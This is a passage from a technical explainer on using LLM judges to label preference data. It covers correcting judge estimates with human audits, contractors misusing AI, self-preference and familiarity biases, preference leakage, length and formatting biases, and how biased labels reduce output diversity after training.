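Here p is the judge's rate on the n pairs, m is the number of audited pairs, d is the share of them on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the average difference between the judge's labels and people's. If they disagree on 22% of the audited pairs, the margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. The judge's 50,000 labels reduce the margin about as much as auditing 180 more pairs would. If the judge disagreed with people on only 6% of pairs and favoured the new policy by 2 points more than people did, the margin would fall to 1.6 points, the same as with nearly 3,900 human labels. With this correction, a poor judge is safe to use but saves very little human labelling.

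When there are few human labels, the correction can be less accurate than using those labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence of this and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. A newer version of the method gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. In the example, a weight of 0 gives 55% and a weight of 1 gives 56%.

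*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that, on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), uncorrected judge labels gave biased win rates and could change the ranking of models. A related correction brought the bias close to zero. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected ranking was already almost correct, and the correction mainly added noise from the small human sample.

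None of this corrects the labels. The team has a good estimate of how often people prefer the new policy, but it doesn't know which of the judge's 50,000 verdicts are wrong. If it trains the policy on those labels, the policy will still learn the judge's bias.

### How good are the human labels?

All these methods treat people's labels as the standard, but some of those labels may come from a model. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media report, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, which can include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking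 the worst answer.

These are a few anonymous accounts, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The effect on an audit depends on what the dishonest annotators do. Suppose the judge's true agreement with people is 75%, and one label in ten is dishonest:

| Source of the dishonest labels | Agreement the audit reports |
|---|---|
| A model that agrees with the judge 95% of the time | 77.0% |
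| Random choices | 72.5% |
| Deliberately choosing the worse answer | about 70% |

Annotators who choose at random or sabotage the task make the judge look worse than it is. Annotators who secretly use AI make it look better, which is more dangerous because the audit then partly compares one model with another. Annotators who use AI may also agree well with each other, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are sound.

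To catch people who choose at random, the team can mix in pairs with an obvious answer and show some pairs twice to see whether the choices match. Someone who copies a model's answers will probably pass both checks. Software for detecting AI text won't help much either. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check contractors' work should not use it because it is unreliable, and should look instead at the overall pattern. Contractors mentioned repetitive wording and very fast work as signs of AI use. For a small audit, it may be safest to have a few lawyers the team knows label the pairs in its office.

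Experts can also share a judge's preferences. In a 2026 study reported by Times Higher Education, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews written by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The editors generally agreed with the judge, so a preference for AI text isn't always a bias.

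The study can't show whether the judge can tell a good review from a bad one, though. The judge always chose the AI review, so its kappa is zero, and it agreed with the editors 87% of the time only because they preferred the AI review that often. Ten pairs are also too few to show in which cases the editors preferred the human review, which are the cases the judge would have got wrong.

### Repeating the check

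An audit describes one judge and one set of answers at one time. Netflix repeats its audit every week for a judge that checks short texts telling viewers why a title might suit them (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). The system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts a week during its trials. If the judge rejects a text, a model rewrites it up to three times, and the system drops it if it still fails.

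Each week, people re-score about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that passed at once, some that passed after rewriting and some that the system dropped, so it can reveal good texts that the judge rejected as well as bad ones that it let through. It also favours new titles, where the judge is most likely to go wrong. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority, and requires

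judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

If three raters score 88%, 92% and 96%, the average is 92% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge needs at least 84%, two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week, with scores of 80%, 88% and 96%, it needs only 72%. Lowering the bar this way avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but careless raters lower it too. The test is somewhat stricter for the judge than for the raters, because their own votes count towards the majority and the judge's doesn't.

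If the judge falls below the limit, Netflix revises its rubric, and a person has to approve the new version. The judge never fell below the limit during the five-week trial, so this process hasn't yet been tested in live use. Readers found faults that the scores had missed. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every requirement but read oddly. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary of the company's blog post of 14 October, adds that some satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective. When a fault recurs, Kong and colleagues rewrite the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow.

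The answers in a preference dataset can change quickly, because each round of training changes how the policy responds. The tenancy-law team should draw a fresh audit sample after each round and whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions. It should also draw one when the law changes, since last year's labels may now favour answers that give the wrong deadline.

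## How judges favour familiar phrasing, related models and fixed formats

The overall rate of disagreement between the tenancy-law team's judge and its lawyers doesn't show whether the judge's errors follow a pattern that the policy could learn. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two such patterns besides position bias. Judges favoured long answers even when shorter ones were as good or better, and they seemed to favour their own answers. Later researchers traced part of the second pattern to a preference for familiar text, and found that judges also favour answers from related models.

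### Measuring self-preference

A judge that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Self-preference means rating them above what people's ratings warrant. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure it by comparing how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other)

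A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or another model's, and 1 if it always picks its own. Eight models judged pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or about 42%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed a clear bias towards their own answers, while three others slightly underrated theirs.

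The measure can exaggerate the bias of a strong model. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so an unusually large share of the votes against it may have been mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 90 pairs out of 100, voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time, and the judge is always right. Voters will then choose the other answer in 18 pairs, 9 of them by mistake, so the judge will agree with them in only half. It will agree with them in 81 of the remaining 82 pairs. This perfect judge gets a bias score of 0.49, nearly as high as GPT-4's.

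### The familiarity account

GPT-4 didn't know which answers were its own, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for something in the text that could give it away. They proposed perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model because it generated them using the same probabilities. A judge that favoured low-perplexity text would therefore favour its own answers, even without recognising them.

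To test this, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They couldn't obtain perplexities for the two GPT models, so they used the six open ones. Five of the six favoured the more familiar answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs written by two other models. For four of the six judges, the same difference in perplexity had about the same effect in both groups, so authorship added little beyond familiarity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured familiar text more than people did.

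In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 opened with a stock disclaimer that, as a language model, it couldn't see the user's surroundings, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 gave only the list. People preferred the direct answer, and GPT-3.5 as judge also chose it, but GPT-4 as judge chose its own. The disclaimer is the kind of phrase that would be familiar to GPT-4, but nobody can confirm that this explains its choice without GPT-4's perplexities.

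For preference data, a judge's bias towards familiar text matters more than its bias towards its own answers. When the tenancy-law team samples both answers from its own policy and uses another model as judge, the judge has written neither answer, but it can still favour the more conventionally phrased one in every pair.

### Evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference that perplexity doesn't fully explain. Their judges answered yes-or-no questions about single outputs, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers had run the tests, so they knew the correct answers. For each judge, they took the outputs that failed and calculated

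ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share for unrelated models' failures

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but on average only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed. The ratio of the two rates is 20, and a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. GPT-5 was by far the most extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and Qwen3-235B was slightly below 1.

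Some of GPT-5's excess arises because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program. A model that misreads a problem when writing the program may misread it the same way when judging, so the cause may not be a matter of taste.

Pombal and colleagues then tested the familiarity explanation on the nine open models whose perplexities they could calculate. They compared each judge's own outputs only with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated the ratio separately for the judge's own outputs that it correctly identified and those it didn't.

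| Ratio for own outputs | Programming | Health advice | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar quarter of outputs | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge recognised its own output | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge didn't recognise it | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

When all the outputs were familiar to the judge, self-preference remained in programming, nearly disappeared in health advice and disappeared completely in instruction following. The comparison works only for the most familiar quarter of outputs, because a judge's own outputs rarely fall in the other three. Perplexity also still varies within that quarter.

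The recognition results suggest that authorship matters in programming, but judges may instead be more likely to identify a program as their own because they consider it correct. Familiarity also does not easily explain the earlier finding in *Fairness or Fluency?* that some judges favoured answers in a particular language even after allowing for perplexity. Familiarity seems to be one of several causes, and its importance varies with the task.

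### Whether better answers explain the preference

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether a model that prefers its own answer is right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

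The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen2.5 judge picked its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference is explained by its answers being better. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose it has the right answer in 950 out of 1,000 such pairs and always picks it. If it also picks its own wrong answer in 43 of the remaining 50, about 96% of its choices in its own favour are still correct. The problem would barely affect overall accuracy, but the judge would mislabel most of the pairs from which a policy could learn something the judge doesn't know. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced this error.

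A judge may also pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The surplus is

P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the opponent each time. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, leaving a surplus of 23 points. In mathematics it was slightly less likely to pick its own wrong answers than other models'.

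The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs in all. Difficulty in judging the question accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Self-preference remained mainly in larger models, such as the bigger Qwen2.5 judges. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so those results also depend on those models' preferences.

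The control probably also removes some genuine bias. If another model's wrong answer is written in a style similar to the judge's, the judge may favour it for the same reason it favours its own, and the subtraction cancels this out. The 10.4% that remains measures bias specific to the judge's own text, not its preference for a whole style of writing.

How a team should fix wrong labels depends on what caused them. A judge that can't work out when a landlord must return a deposit needs the rules or a reference answer. If the judge can apply the rules but still picks the answer that resembles its own, the team has more reason to try an unrelated judge.

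Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all 300 on a seven-point scale. Since every selection used sentences from the same list, no model could recognise its own phrasing.

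GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points above the others, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The average advantage judges gave their own selections then fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, but the effect across all ten was not significant in an analysis that let the bias vary between judges. These results fit the idea that self-preference depends on phrasing, but the task is too different from ordinary answering to settle the question.

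The judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as the judge's own rather than another model's, whether or not the description was true. Chae and colleagues named no models, so reputation can't explain the increase. A prompt for labelling preference pairs should therefore give no clue to which model wrote which answer.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

A judge from another company avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but it may still favour models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures resemblance by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong ones.

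The similarity measure corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 60% on questions with four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 41% of questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.32. The calculation uses the probabilities the models give to all the options, so two models that narrowly disagree count as more alike than two that confidently disagree.

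Nine language models judged whether other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since accurate models resemble each other. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it was still significant for every judge.

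A judge's preference for related models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher than the small Qwen model, 51% to 41%.

These judges marked single answers, so the correlations don't measure how often similarity would change the label on a preference pair. The likely mechanism applies to pairs too, at least when the question has a right answer. If the judge and the policy have learned the same error about notice periods, the judge will accept the policy's mistake and may reject the correct answer. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a strong judge from a different company may be less independent than the team expects.

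### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to the model it evaluates through that model's training data. Suppose GPT-4o writes example answers, a smaller model learns to imitate them, and GPT-4o then judges the smaller model. It may reward habits that the smaller model learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this bias and distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that generates the training data: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or they can belong to the same model family.

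In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers, and had the large models compare the students. For each student, they calculated how far the win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the two teachers' figures:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

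The leakage score is the mean excess for the two students. If each teacher chose its own student 62% of the time and the other teacher chose that student 38% of the time, the average would be 50% and the score about 24%. This is close to the score for GPT-4o and Gemini when the student was Mistral-7B. The table shows how the score varied with the relation between data generator and judge.

| Relation | Leakage score |
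|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Relatedness alone doesn't predict the size of the effect. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were only −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, even though each teacher judged its own student. The two teachers may have similar preferences. Because the score only compares them with each other, it would still be near zero if both overrated the same habits, which they could be doing here.

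Judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a simple classifier identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the students had inherited something recognisable. To find out what, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers. In a later run with GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, to 9.8% when it removed formatting and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference, while removing style or formatting lowered the score by about 4 points. The judges' preference for familiar text seems to depend on an answer's style and formatting at least as much as on its exact words.

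Preference labels passed on less of this than example answers did. In another experiment, the large models labelled pairs of the student's own answers, and the student was then trained on those labels with DPO. The score was 5.2%, roughly what it would be if each judge chose its own student 53% of the time and the other's 47%. The smaller effect makes sense, because a judge that only chooses between the student's answers has fewer chances to pass on its style than one that writes the examples. Li and colleagues measured this for one pair of judges, and longer or repeated training might pass on more. The gap between the two methods also supports the earlier suspicion that GPT-4's scores favoured policies trained to imitate its answers.

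### Length, formatting and other surface features

Judges also react to features that have little to do with who wrote the answer. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to measure 12 such biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had labelled. For most biases, a model rewrote the better answer to weaken a feature, such as neat formatting, and rewrote the worse answer to add it, while keeping the content of both. For the others, the researchers changed only the context, for example by adding a claim that most people preferred the worse answer.

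They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

flip rate = verdicts correct before the change and wrong after it / verdicts correct before it

The table gives the flip rates for five features. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier. The last is a reward model.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Cited authority | Confident tone | Agreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
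| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

Length and formatting biased the judges most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict twice as often for formatting as for length, while o4-mini did the reverse. Adding references to authorities had little effect on the stronger judges.

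The flip rate exaggerates the harm to good judges because it counts only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. However, the benchmark may also understate the harm to strong judges. The researchers discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label, to remove cases where rewriting had changed the quality, but this probably also removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge.

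Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these biases. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one had an overall flip rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. A team that chose between them by accuracy alone could easily pick the one more sensitive to formatting and length.

The judges available in late 2026 still have these preferences, as the earlier results for Claude Opus 5.5 on length and Kimi-K3 on elaborate formatting show.

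### Comparing people's tastes with judges'

A judge's preference for long or well-formatted answers is a bias only to the extent that people don't share it. JudgeBiasBench has no human labels for the rewritten pairs, so some of its flips might match what people would choose. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares people and judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The human labels came from 102 researchers, and four open models judged each pair in both orders.

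They fitted a separate statistical model to each set of choices. It estimates how the chance of choosing an answer changes with one feature while the others stay the same. One of the features is the variety of the cited sources:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations of the same paper give a variety of 0, and four citations of four different papers give 2. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer rises by one standard deviation.

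| | Researchers | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma3-27B | Qwen3-30B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |

People and model judges both favoured varied sources, but the judges gave variety about three to four times as much weight as people did. Unlike the researchers, the judges could not open the sources. The judges differed widely in how they treated the number of citations. Skywork, which was trained specifically to judge, penalised extra citations far more than people did.

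Length did not significantly affect the researchers' choices, but Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. All four judges also gave much more weight to content missing from the other answer than people did. Since the analysis holds length constant, this preference is separate from any preference for longer answers. A policy trained on such labels could learn to add sources and side points that its readers don't particularly want.

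These people were experts judging scientific answers, so tenants may have quite different tastes. The statistical model also shows only associations, since nobody added or removed citations to see whether the choice would change. Still, the team shouldn't assume a standard list of biases and correct for it, because judges can differ. Of four judges that read the same pairs, two showed no clear response to the number of citations, while for another it was one of the strongest influences.

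The team can check its own audit sample for such biases by adapting the measure of self-preference. Suppose lawyers prefer the longer answer in 150 audited pairs and the shorter one in another 150. If the judge agrees with them on 132 pairs in the first group (88%) and 93 in the second (62%), the length bias is 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Using groups of equal size avoids the distortion that affected GPT-4's score, where people nearly always preferred one side.

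This judge agrees with the lawyers on 75% of the pairs overall. Another judge could have the same overall agreement by matching them on 75% of the pairs in both groups, and its errors wouldn't push the policy towards longer answers. But longer answers also tend to contain more lists and citations, so the gap of 0.26 may not come from length alone. To separate the effects of these features, the team would need an analysis like Hou and colleagues' and probably many more than 300 labelled pairs.

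## How biased labels make a trained model's answers more alike

Several kinds of letter would work well for a tenant with a broken boiler. The letter could be firm or friendly, and could open with the law or with the facts. If the judge's labels consistently favour one kind, training makes the policy write that kind more often, until most tenants get much the same letter. Homogeneity, meaning similarity among answers where many different ones would do, is a problem only for open questions like this, not for questions with one correct answer, such as the deadline for returning a deposit.

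In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this loss of variety to typicality bias, a preference for conventional text over equally good but less common text. They derive the effect from the training objective that RLHF and DPO share.

### From a slight preference to a dominant answer

Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer into its quality and a bonus for being conventional:

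r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the quality of answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of writing that answer, and α is the strength of the bias. Like perplexity, the log-probability indicates how conventional a text is.

With a penalty weight of β, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), as explained earlier. The bonus contributes exp(α log π₀ / β), which equals π₀ to the power α/β. The trained policy is therefore

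π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and only quality changes the probabilities. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones.

Suppose the starting model writes three equally good letters, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. The quality term is the same for all three and cancels out, so the new probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the old ones: 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. Letter A goes from being 2.5 times as likely as letter C to about 16 times as likely.

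An unusual letter can survive if it is better by a large enough margin. With these values, C's true quality would have to be 0.18 points higher than A's for C to keep its original odds against A.

The calculation assumes that the letters are equally good, that the reward model has learned the labels' bias exactly, and that training reaches the best possible policy for that reward. Real training usually stops earlier. The formula also assumes that the labeler would write each letter with the same probability as the starting model, which may not be true of a judge from another model family. If the judge's probabilities are p_J, the bias multiplies the starting probabilities by p_J to the power α/β instead.

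Suppose such a judge would write A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, so that C is the most familiar to it. One round of training moves the policy from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 21%, 28% and 52%. The policy is as varied as before, but C is now its most likely answer, and a second round with the same judge raises C to 80%. Another team's policy with different starting probabilities would also move towards C if trained with the same judge. A shared judge could thus make different companies' models more alike. However, the leakage that Li and colleagues measured from preference labels was small, so one round may move a policy only part of the way.

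### What repeated rounds do

Developers often train in rounds, labelling fresh answers from the improved policy each time. The result of a second round depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference, and on whether the labeller's preferences change along with the policy. The table continues the example with γ at 3. Its last column gives the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the chance that two samples are the same letter.

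| | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| One round | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Two rounds, penalty for leaving the original model, same taste | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Two rounds, penalty for leaving the new model, same taste | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Two rounds, penalty for leaving the new model, taste follows the policy | 99% | 1% | 0.03% | 1.0 |

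In the last row, training cubes the probabilities a second time, so each original probability is raised to the ninth power. This could happen when a policy judges its own answers, since it usually gives them high probability. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy, and each round starts from that policy. In the formula above, this means an α of 1 and no quality term, so with β at 0.5 every round would cube the probabilities. Such sharpening can help if the policy's most likely answer is usually correct, as it may be in mathematics, but with letters it only removes alternatives.

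*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for models that learn by imitating a selection of their own outputs. If the selection favours high-reward outputs, the average reward rises from round to round while the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. Several different answers could still tie for the highest reward, but typicality bias breaks such ties in favour of the more typical answer.

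Keeping old data in the training set doesn't necessarily prevent loss of variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly fitted simple statistical distributions to samples from their own earlier versions. With 100 points per round, adding each new sample to the old ones preserved 99% of the original spread. When the procedure also selected points close to a narrow reference set, only 8% remained (7% with 300 points). The simulation is far simpler than a language model, but it separates the effect of selection from that of retraining.

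Answers can also be selected with several reward functions instead of one. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this can lead to a stable mix of answers that score highly on different reward functions.

There is less evidence from language models. *DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary training on a model's own answers with a version that selects varied ones. The second version produced more diverse answers after every round, and the gap grew. The gap could have grown because ordinary training reduced variety, because the other version increased it, or both.

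### How strong the bias is in people and in judges

People have this bias too. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from human ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more conventional answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure how conventional each answer was, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

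Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. If so, part of the estimate reflects good judgment.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a γ of 6.7, which is extreme sharpening, but the effect is milder when α applies to the average per token. Suppose half of a policy's letters are conventional, with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and the other half are less usual, at −1.2. If one point on the rating scale counts as one point of reward, the conventional letters gain 0.57 × 0.2 = 0.114 points over the others. Training then makes them about three times as likely relative to the others, which raises their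 share from 50% to 76%. If a judge were twice as biased as people, their share would rise to 91%.

It is unclear whether model judges are more biased than people. Wataoka and colleagues found that four of six open models favoured familiar text more strongly than people did. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) casts doubt on one explanation, that training a model to write predictably also teaches it to prefer predictable writing. The study followed two model families from the base model through SFT and DPO, testing them as both writers and judges of stories. The models' writing became more predictable at each stage, on all ten prompts in both families, but their choices of the better story barely changed. No trained judge's estimated probability of picking the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point above its base model's.

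This result concerns only the change during training, so a base model could already have preferred familiar text. When asked which story was more creative, however, all the trained judges failed a basic competence check that both base models passed.

A judge that is too consistent can also make a trained model's answers more alike. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. They preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, and individual readers differed widely. A model judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. This preference appeared with five versions of the judge and was partly linked to surface style.

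Because the judge favours one style more consistently than readers do, training on its labels reduces variety more. Suppose a policy writes half its stories in each style, and the reward model reproduces these preferences exactly. With β at 0.5, training on the human labels would raise the favoured style to 60% of the policy's stories, while training on the judge's labels would raise it to 99.97%. Readers often disagree, so their labels give the two styles similar rewards. The judge's labels show almost none of that disagreement, so they give the favoured style a much higher reward.

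### Ways to measure variety

Measuring the effect in real models requires a definition of how different two answers are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used four measures on sets of 16 answers to the same prompt:

- Lexical diversity counts the different words and short phrases in the answers, adjusted for the number expected in texts of that length.
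- Semantic diversity compares meanings. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity of two lists, averaged over all pairs, and it is 0 when all the answers mean the same.
- The Vendi score is an effective number of different answers. It ranges from 1 for 16 identical answers to 16 for answers with nothing in common.
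- Logical diversity uses a classifier to check whether one answer follows from another or contradicts it. More contradictions give a higher score.

The Vendi score comes from a table of the similarities between all the answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where each λ is an eigenvalue of that table divided by the number of answers. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4. The second answer therefore adds less than half an answer's worth of variety.

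Lexical and semantic diversity can change in opposite directions. In stories written by Olmo 3, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a version trained for reasoning, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used a wider range of words to tell more similar stories. A team that measured only lexical diversity would have concluded that variety had increased.

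### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 is useful for this question because the Allen Institute published the model after every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of the 7-billion-parameter version, both trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

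| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety before training on any preference pairs. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples in its SFT data, and the researchers suspect that answers from so few sources were too similar. The Instruct line's SFT started from the less varied Think model but increased its variety, probably because its examples came from a wider range of sources.

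The Instruct line lost more variety during DPO than the Think line did. A GPT model had judged nearly half of the Instruct line's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, while all of the Think line's roughly 200,000 pairs came from delta learning, without a judge. The judge could explain the Instruct line's larger loss, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does.

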